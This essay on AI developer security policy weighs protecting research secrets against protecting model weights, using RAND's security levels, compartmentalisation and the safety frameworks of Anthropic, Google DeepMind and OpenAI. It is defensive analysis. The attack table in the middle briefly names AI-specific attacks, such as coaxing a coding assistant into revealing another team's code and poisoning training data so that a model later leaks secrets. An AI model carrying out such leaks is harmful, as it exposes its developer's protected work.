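This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a leading developer's advantage consists mainly of secrets. But the calculation gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so a breakthrough made halfway through would fall partly into the remainder. The data also end only six months after o1 came out.

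Copying has limits too. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, and notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would presumably need fewer experiments if they were getting every important method from American companies. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, which doesn't require learning any secret method.

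Aschenbrenner seems right that research secrets need protection earlier than model weights do, but he probably overstates how long protection would preserve a lead. Methods that customers can notice in a product may stay exclusive for only a few months after release, while a trick for preparing data could stay secret for years because it leaves little trace in the product. A developer should save its strictest protection for secrets that are both valuable and hard to rediscover.

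### Why a cap on outgoing data does little

A two-page description of a method takes up about 5 kilobytes, and two terabytes of weights are 400 million times larger. Even RAND's tightest example of a cap, 400 kilobytes an hour, would let the description out in 45 seconds. A large training program with 50,000 lines of code might take up 2 megabytes and get out in five hours. Any cap that stopped these files would also stop ordinary work.

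Many leaks wouldn't cross the network. Participants in the RAND study said someone could give away the idea behind the transformer in a phone call or at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend.

A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but a training method may be in a code library, a planning document, a chat thread and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Engineers need some of that information to run the system. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need the implementation details of a breakthrough, although more need the general idea. For some breakthroughs, however, the general idea is most of the value.

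Knowledge of what failed is also worth protecting, because a list of 50 approaches that didn't work fits on a page and could save a rival months of experiments.

### RAND's 44 ways to obtain a secret

RAND published its study of research secrets on 20 July 2026. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten remotely, and the researchers interviewed eight experts in more depth. They also reviewed published cases and asked participants and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to comment on a draft.

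Each expert gave a yes-or-no judgement on whether an attack was feasible and whether defenders could prevent it. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores, then compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences. They used the resulting "gap scores" to find and adjust draft security levels that were too weak or too strict. But they don't publish the scores, and the appendix they cite for the full results is about compartments, so readers can't check how large any particular gap was.

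The resulting list has 44 attacks. RAND's earlier study of weights already included 38 of them.

| Category | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking the login system |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy of a document |
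| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal another team's code |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing out a researcher at a conference |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Bugging a meeting room |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with open-source software |

The six new attacks are approaches to former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information. Most of them work because a secret is small enough for someone to learn by seeing or hearing it. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers walked around offices at 46 companies and obtained sensitive information by sight in 91 per cent of attempts.

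The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit ordinary weaknesses such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised open-source software. They were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning secrets obtained through people, including staff who reveal them without realising it.

The group included eight specialists in security engineering or leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research. It was therefore better qualified to judge how attackers work than how much the defences would slow research.

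### Five levels of protection for secrets

RAND calls its levels for secrets ISL1 to ISL5 (for "insight security level"). They mirror SL1 to SL5, its levels for weights, and each adds protections to those of the matching level.

| Level | Main additions | Separation between research teams |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test models, intrusion detection, confidentiality agreements that cover methods | None |
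| ISL2 | Encrypted devices and messages, staff training, exit procedures, limits on training models with secret material | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or USB drives, document labels, clear desks, screening and behavioural monitoring | Codenamed compartments with access lists and monitored transfers |
| ISL4 | Air-gapped networks, soundproof and shielded rooms, exit searches, travel rules, review of publications | Separate encryption keys, and two-person access to the most sensitive secrets |
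| ISL5 | SCIF-standard buildings, government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Separate staff, facilities and suppliers for the top compartments |

A compartment is a group of secrets that only approved people can see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, to show how compartments work. She selects training data and wants to know how the choice of data affects another team's secret training recipe.

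Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At ISL3, an approved researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system flags the transfer because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

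At ISL4, two people have to approve the summary. Chen's copy contains a hidden marker that would identify her if the copy leaked, and her computer tracks any document she creates from it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who can't see technical material relay her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people transfer it on a drive. A spy on Chen's team would learn almost nothing about the recipe, but an answer that once took minutes to get might take days.

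### Why compartments have to come before the discovery

Making compartments work takes much longer than announcing a rule about sharing research, which a developer could do tomorrow. RAND gives no estimate for compartments alone, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some measures at the top two levels could need years of preparation.

The company first has to decide what its secrets are and where to draw the boundaries between them. It might separate architecture from data, or current products from future research. The boundaries have to match how people work, and the company has to revise them when projects merge or change direction. Engineers then have to apply them to every code library, document store and chat system.

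An AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to another team that isn't allowed to open the files. A developer with ten compartments may therefore need ten assistants, each with its own access restrictions. The developer also has to keep secrets out of the training data of models that other teams or customers will use.

At ISL5, managers have to reorganise research so that nobody needs access to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. This is especially hard in AI, where improving a model often means combining work on data, architecture and training. The developer must also give researchers soundproof offices and vet far more people than the few who can copy weights.

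Researchers' habits may take as long to change as buildings do. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people advance by publishing and talking about their work. They may not recognise which details are sensitive, particularly when a friendly stranger asks good questions. Physicists had the same difficulty in 1940, when Fermi lost his temper at Szilard's request for secrecy.

OpenAI is a partial example. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* describes "information tenting", under which staff could discuss o1 only with colleagues cleared for the project. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system separates even senior staff by project. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after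 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. So a well-funded developer with a clear motive was still expanding its controls in 2025.

Compartments also do almost nothing to protect a secret that many employees already know. If 1,000 people know a method and the company restricts it to 50, the other 950 still remember it. The restriction protects only later improvements, so a developer needs to set up the compartment before the research begins.

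### What secrecy costs

In a department of 200 researchers, 19,900 pairs of people could discuss their work. If the developer divides them into ten compartments of 20, only 1,900 pairs can still talk freely. A spy in one compartment might see only a tenth of the secrets, but more than nine in ten of the possible conversations now need permission. Most of those conversations would never have happened anyway, but some would have led to good ideas.

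Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow research by 10 per cent. He argues that keeping 90 per cent of America's progress as a national advantage is better than letting rivals steal all of it. That comparison is too stark, because rivals do not obtain every method immediately, and secrecy does not keep them ignorant for long.

His point about incentives is stronger. Over two years, a 10 per cent slowdown sets a developer back 2.4 months. If secrecy delays a foreign rival by six months, the developer still gains on that rival. But an equally capable American competitor that ignored security would be 2.4 months ahead, unless thieves or former employees had helped others catch up with it. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and a shared requirement would make strict secrecy easier to accept.

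Aschenbrenner also expects gradual tightening to be less disruptive than a sudden crackdown on the eve of a major breakthrough. This seems right, and the same seems true of a cap on outgoing data. He points to trading firms as evidence that secrecy is compatible with fast research. People at some of these firms told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy their advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. But a trading firm can often test an idea with a small team, while training a frontier model takes many teams whose work has to fit together.

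RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against states and expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproofing and shielding essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted their value.

Compartmentalization could also harm safety research. Buck thinks the most useful inside information concerns how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong. Hiding those details from a company's own safety team would protect very little from rivals and could leave dangerous mistakes undiscovered.

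### How the order of work changes

A developer that ranks secrets first starts with its researchers, and one that ranks weights first starts with its servers.

| When | Secrets first | Weights first |
|---|---|---|
| First few months | Restrict sensitive documents and chats, tighten exit procedures, train staff | Gather copies of the weights, cut the number of people who can copy them, introduce a loose cap on outgoing data |
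| Next year or two | Set up compartments, vet most researchers, restrict AI assistants | Move tools into an enclave, lower the cap, vet the people who handle weights |
| Slow projects to begin now | Secure offices for researchers, separate facilities for the top compartments | Secure data centre, chips with the required security features |

Developers who rank secrets first still need the measures in the right-hand column, because access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and a model trained on internal research notes may be able to repeat what it learned. RAND suggests that a developer could reasonably combine SL4 for weights with ISL2 for secrets. A developer couldn't combine ISL4 for secrets with SL2 for weights under RAND's system, because ISL4 includes the SL4 protections for weights.

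For most developers, the evidence favours spending more on protecting weights while applying ISL2 across the company and strictly compartmentalising a few projects. Many methods spread within months, and computing power explains most of the difference between leading models. Fully compartmentalising all research would be a large burden, and competitors will soon find many of the protected ideas themselves.

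That balance could shift if one company uses AI to speed up its research and pulls well ahead. Buck expects such a company to have less reason to release its models quickly, so outsiders would learn less from its products and each secret would last longer. The company would also make discoveries faster than it could reorganise its teams, so the compartments for automated research should be working before that research speeds up.

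## Company policies that tie security to model capability

The leading developers mostly tie stronger security to test results instead of dates. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promise more protection once a model has one of them. The level of ability that triggers this protection is called a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA. Most of those policies contain capability thresholds.

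### How a threshold rule works

Under these policies, a developer describes a worrying capability and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer must add stronger security. Under a strict policy, the developer can't release the model, or even continue training it, until that security works.

This spares a company from paying for heavy security while its models are harmless, and it doesn't have to predict when a dangerous model will arrive. The rule suits quick measures such as login keys. For a slow measure, the result depends on the warning time, which runs from the day a model crosses the threshold to the day the developer needs the protection:

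time without protection = lead time − warning time

Many thresholds describe the ability that makes a model dangerous, so developers get almost no warning. Suppose a building takes 30 months to construct, and a developer starts it on the day its model crosses such a threshold. The developer must then either hold the model back until the building is finished or proceed without the building. Few companies would wait that long while competitors carried on.

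An earlier threshold would help, and Anthropic's first policy had a version of one. Its tests were meant to leave a sixfold gap in scale between current models and dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of a normal year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, the margin lasts about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

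Tests can also fail to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report on an unreleased model. In the report, the company said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### The arithmetic of warning time

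METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. If the trend holds:

growth in task length = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

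The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. Over a two-year building project, that limit would double 6.7 times, a roughly 100-fold increase to about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work.

The same formula gives the latest point at which a threshold could trigger each measure and still be useful. Suppose a developer will need SL5 when models can handle 1,000-hour tasks, about six months of full-time work. The table uses the illustrative lead times from the 2029 schedule.

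| Measure | Assumed lead time | Growth during the work | Task length at which work must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login keys | 1 month | 1.2-fold | 825 hours |
| Vetted staff | 18 months | 32-fold | 31 hours |
| Secure building | 30 months | About 320-fold | 3 hours |
| Chips with the required security features | 36 months | About 1,000-fold | 1 hour |

Models reached one-hour tasks in about March 2025. On these assumptions, developers should have approached chip manufacturers then, and will need to start vetting staff in only a few weeks. A model that can do an hour's work does not seem dangerous, so a threshold set early enough to prompt work on chips looks far too low when a model crosses it. This makes the threshold hard to defend inside a company.

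The danger point of 1,000 hours is arbitrary, but raising it tenfold, to 10,000 hours, delays the date of need by only 12 months. The growth rate matters more. METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow 11-fold in two years, and a developer could wait to order chips until models handled 28-hour tasks. Models can almost do this now, so a developer has no reason to wait for a further sign even if growth follows the slower trend.

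### What the three policies promise

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Main thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, known or novel; misaligned models in sensitive roles; automated research | Misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks; faster or automated AI research | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement |
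| Attackers it plans to stop | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | For misuse risks, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | No named classes |
| RAND level | About SL4, as advice to the whole industry | SL2 with additions for misuse; SL3 and SL4 for AI research in the 2025 version | None |
| Dated plan for slow measures | Data centre security within a wider goal for July 2027; no date for isolated networks | None in the framework | None in the framework |

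Google DeepMind has tightened its rules since February 2025, when it began recommending a security level for each capability threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). The September 2025 version recommended SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for those that can fully automate it. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026) followed on 17 April 2026 and made two main changes, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It introduced "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It also added tracked capability levels, which trigger an assessment and some protective work when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

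The tracked levels are the feature best suited to security measures that take years. If Google began designing a secure data centre when a model reached the tracked level, it would gain the time between that level and the critical one. But Google could instead treat a few more tests as proportionate early action. The promises are also less firm than the table suggests, because Google wrote in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules.

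OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls once a model reaches "High" capability and lists types of control, such as layered defences and access limits. At "Critical", it requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified the safeguards and security needed, which it had not done when the framework was published. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI may have revised these terms since April 2025.

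According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities. OpenAI has since released it. A slower release gives OpenAI time to improve its safeguards against misuse, but the weights are worth stealing throughout the delay.

### The ASL-3 standard of 2025

Anthropic has gone furthest in applying a threshold rule. Its AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of safeguards against misuse and theft for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared the safeguards before any model clearly needed them, when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

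Anthropic had promised an ASL-3 standard in September 2023 and published a detailed list of planned controls in October 2024, seven months before it activated the standard. The list, still on Anthropic's (2026) policy page, includes requiring several people to approve access to model weights, banning unapproved software, planting decoy files that look like weights, and regularly sweeping offices for listening devices. A company can add nearly all of these to the offices and servers it already has. ASL-3 is therefore good evidence that a threshold rule can deliver fast measures on time, but weak evidence on whether it can do so for measures that require new buildings or chips.

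Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard to cover fewer insider threats. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that its weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing safeguards was more likely than theft to cause this. It also said that few employees could steal a model.

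The argument has some force, since such tricks are common and confirmed thefts are not. But a single capable insider could steal a model's weights and publish them, which would give an unguarded model to anyone with the computers to run it.

According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still limits the ASL-3 security standard to protecting against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. The standard excludes states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. It expects the task to get harder because new computing sites vary in their security, attackers are improving faster than defenders, and theft becomes more attractive each time Anthropic closes a legitimate route to a model's abilities.

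### From a commitment to a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI development, it required security that would protect their weights against states, and warned that a higher standard might be necessary.

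Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for model capabilities in both novel biological weapons and automated research. It writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

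Promises to delay development remain, but they depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match their protection, and delay if necessary.

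Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic argues that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against promising to build a shielded data hall. The hall would protect Anthropic's weights whatever its competitors do, and Anthropic could keep training elsewhere during construction. The hall would be less valuable if a state could steal an equally good model from a careless competitor, but that wouldn't prevent Anthropic from keeping a promise to build it.

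### The research threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had seen from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier versions. In the original, of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened.

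Either of two conditions meets the policy's threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to this. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration is likely to follow.

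It is hard to tell when a developer has crossed such a threshold. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. In August it reported an acceleration of less than twofold, but METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. If the baseline is ninefold progress a year, an acceleration of 1.97 gives 76-fold progress and an acceleration of 2 gives 81-fold. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

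Letting the company act on a forecast makes sense, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check this forecast, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for those models.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to reach any RAND level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list with target dates. The table shows progress on the main security items, based on the roadmap Anthropic updated on 19 October.

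| Security item | Status |
|---|---|
| Research on protection against the best-resourced attackers | Two prototype projects broadly complete by the end of September 2026 |
| Central records of critical AI development, which AI searches for threats and suspicious insiders | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Hardening of internal systems, data centres and computing platforms | "Strong majority" of a list due 1 July 2027 |
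| Protection at about SL4 | Recommended to the industry, with no date |

Part of what the threshold calls for already exists, and most of the rest is due within eight months of the announcement. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow more than fourfold between the announcement and 1 July 2027. Security that would stop a state does not exist, and the policy no longer requires Anthropic to build it.

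The roadmap's record on slow measures is mixed. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier targets, shows that the candidate projects in February 2026 included a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, a pilot of continuous staff vetting, and a plan to protect its most valuable research secrets. In April Anthropic chose two other projects: a small mock-up of its research under extreme security, including isolated networks, and a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would expose a tampered model. Anthropic may be pursuing the rejected ideas elsewhere, but it has not published dates for them.

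In May the company postponed the deadline for the mock-up's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that more people could work on general hardening. It also wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The delay follows RAND's general rule, but RAND's exception for slow measures seems to apply to isolated networks.

By October Anthropic had examined the systems that would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections. It had built prototype environments to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put off the matching physical controls in favour of other work. It added data centre physical security to the July 2027 goal only in October, as its own building programme grew. No other developer appears to have published comparable preparations.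 But a project that began on 19 October 2026 would not finish until April 2029 if it took the 30 months assumed for a secure building.

Some critics consider SL4 too low for this stage. In a reply to *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI safety will involve, one reader argued that developers need at least SL5 once AI multiplies the output of AI research more than fivefold. Output and progress are different measures, so a doubling of progress doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that point. If the acceleration compounds, though, the time between a doubling of progress and a fivefold increase in output could be much shorter than any construction project.

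### Estimates of developers' present security

Few outsiders have graded AI developers on RAND's scale, and those who have are making informed guesses. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April and meant as a realistic forecast, describes a fictional leading American developer that is at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3.

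Anthropic's description of ASL-3 fits roughly the same range. ASL-3 covers criminal groups and corporate spies, which correspond to OC3. OC3 also includes some insiders, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones. This suggests protection close to SL3 with a gap on insiders, although a list of attackers can't show whether the controls work. Google's "2+" standard also falls between SL2 and SL3, but it describes the company's commitments rather than an inspector's findings.

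No one appears to have published security grades for individual companies based on inspection. Based on the available evidence, leading developers are about two levels below SL5, and their policies don't commit them to reaching it by any date.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary set of rules from outside the companies. Signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

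The code's security terms apply to the most capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. It must protect the model throughout its life, until it publishes or securely deletes the weights. The measures include a register of every place that holds a copy, encryption, background checks on people who could reach the weights, and limits on physical access. A company may phase in these measures as its models become more capable. The security terms don't cover a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

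An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final text names no level and doesn't explicitly require protection against states, so a company could comply without a shielded building or an isolated network.

A less prominent clause could do more to get slow measures started on time. Signatories must divide risks into tiers, describe the security that each tier will need, and estimate when they will first have a model in a higher tier than any they have reached. They may give a range of dates, but they have to justify it. A regulator could subtract each measure's lead time from that estimate to find when work must start, then ask the developer whether it has begun. The code doesn't require the Commission to do this, or developers to state their lead times.

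## Whether to pay before the need is certain

An honest forecast of when a developer's models will become dangerous helps it schedule security measures that take years, but the forecast may be wrong. The developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a shielded hall it never needs, or wait for certainty and get the hall years too late.

### Preparing before the evidence is clear

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this problem an "evidence dilemma" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that matches top human performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Some of the possible harms are too severe for people to wait and learn from the first case, so they have to prepare protections before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would make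 those protections necessary.

Because powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, Shah and colleagues favour protections that a company can apply quickly when it needs them, and concentrate on those that fit easily into current ways of developing models. This approach suits filters and monitoring software, but a company can have a secure building ready quickly only if it has already built most of it.

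More testing may not settle the question in time. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a trial involving real laboratory work, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer that requires conclusive evidence before starting a 30-month building project could wait indefinitely.

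Nevo recommends developing what SL5 requires, without necessarily deploying all of it, to keep the option open. He points out that this doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since researchers can keep using ordinary systems until someone decides to switch. It should also cost much less than full protection, because the developer doesn't yet need escorts and extra approvals or have to accept slower research. Preparing early can also save money on the building, since security features are simpler and more cost-effective to include at the outset, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

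### When an early start pays

Starting now is worthwhile if:

chance of need × loss if unprotected × share of loss prevented > cost of preparing

Suppose a secure hall costs $500 million more than an ordinary one and takes 30 months to build. If the developer starts in January 2027, the hall is ready in July 2029. If it waits two years for better evidence, that date moves to July 2031. The case for starting early depends on the chance that the need arises between those two dates, when only the early hall would be ready. Suppose also that leaving the model unprotected would cause an expected loss of $20 billion, counting harm to everyone, and that the hall would prevent half of that loss. These figures are all illustrative.

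break-even chance = $500 million ÷ ($20 billion × 0.5) = 5 per cent

The developer should start now if it thinks the chance is above 5 per cent. This calculation somewhat understates the case for starting early. It counts no benefit from starting the hall early if the need arises before July 2029, although the hall would then end the danger two years sooner. It also assumes that waiting saves the whole $500 million, but the developer may have to spend the money later anyway.

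The decision changes if a developer can start with a pilot. Suppose the first $50 million pays for a detailed design, planning permission and a small test hall, and that this work takes a year off later construction. A developer that pays only for the pilot now, and starts the main building in January 2029, finishes in July 2030. If the need is equally likely to arise at any time between July 2029 and July 2031, the pilot provides half the benefit of committing to the whole project now, for a tenth of the cost.

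| Chance that the need arises between July 2029 and July 2031 | Expected net benefit of the pilot alone | Expected net benefit of starting the full hall now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | −$400 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $0 |
| 9% | $400 million | $400 million |
| 20% | $950 million | $1.5 billion |

The pilot pays for itself if the chance is at least 1 per cent. Between 1 and 9 per cent, the developer should run the pilot and hold back the other $450 million. Above 9 per cent, it should start the full hall. A developer that thinks the need is equally likely to arise on any date between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030 would put the chance at 50 per cent.

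The size of the loss is the hardest number to estimate. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites projections that the leading systems of late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion each. A thief would avoid spending roughly that much, but the developer would still have its own copy, and the harm to other people could be far smaller or far larger. If the total loss were only $5 billion, the break-even chance would rise to 20 per cent for the hall and 4 per cent for the pilot. The case for a pilot is therefore strong even for people who doubt the more alarming forecasts.

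### What very high security might cost

The best-known estimate of SL5's cost is a guess. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish suggested about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but warned that his estimate wasn't well calibrated. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, that would be $10 billion, which would make the break-even chance in the example 100 per cent. The argument for early spending therefore depends on whether companies can do the slow preparation without paying for everything else.

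Anthropic gave a firmer but narrower estimate in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, where it expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this estimate vague and asks for a measurable standard of protection. The estimate is still useful as a lower bound for stronger security, because ASL-3 doesn't cover targeted attacks by states. Anthropic later said that it had met the standard at reasonable cost, but that it might not be able to do so for higher levels.

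Nevo estimates that full-scale secure sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts investment in new AI data centres at more than $500 billion. A programme costing $20 billion to $50 billion would be at most 4 to 10 per cent of that.

Delay could cost more than the metal and concrete needed for security. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its total value. If the cost is proportional to time, a three-month wait for security approval would cost about $125 million, and closing a running hall of the same size for a six-month retrofit might cost around $250 million, plus construction costs. These estimates are a reason to settle the security design while the developer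 is still waiting for permits and a power connection, when the extra work may not delay the opening.

No one appears to have published an itemised estimate of what SL5 would cost a single company. Producing one would be another good use of a pilot.

### Why companies may spend too little

A company usually considers only its own losses. If it would bear $2 billion of the $20 billion loss in the example, its break-even chance for the hall rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent. At any chance between those two figures, building the hall early is a good investment for society but a bad one for the company. Even the pilot would have a break-even chance of 10 per cent. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor to use in a future war. The backdoor wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime.

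Competition makes the problem worse. If two companies have the same budget and one spends a third of it on security, the other can spend 50 per cent more on everything else. Ladish thinks commercial incentives may be enough to get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

A former OpenAI researcher gives a harsher explanation in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report based on interviews with over 100 specialists. He guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger of spying but didn't care, because they expected at most a light punishment for bad security, whereas they would lose their power and their chance at glory if they fell behind. He said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and Harris and Harris note that not everyone shares his view. Executives who were unsure about the risk might behave much the same way.

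Threshold policies can also discourage companies from admitting that they need more protection. GovAI notes that under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Early preparation weakens this incentive, because a company that already has a secure hall loses less by declaring that a model needs it. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This commitment would take effect immediately and wouldn't depend on a disputed test result.

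### Who else could pay

If most of the benefit goes to the public, there is a good case for public money. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that companies could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. On that estimate, an SL5 programme that began in January 2027 would finish in 2032 at the earliest.

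Nevo would give the government the largest role. Besides paying for secure sites, the government would fund research on chips and software and perhaps keep a reserve of critical AI components, like the national oil reserve. US intelligence and military hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter to test their defences. This plan deals most directly with harm to others, because taxpayers would pay for protection of which they are the main beneficiaries. But it needs many agencies to cooperate, and a new administration or Congress could cancel it halfway through.

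*AI Security Priorities* proposes a wider mix, including shared facilities, joint research, tax incentives and government purchases that depend on a verified security level. It notes that public-private partnerships often have contracts of more than 20 years, which would suit projects with long lead times. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked whether those interests had influenced the advice.

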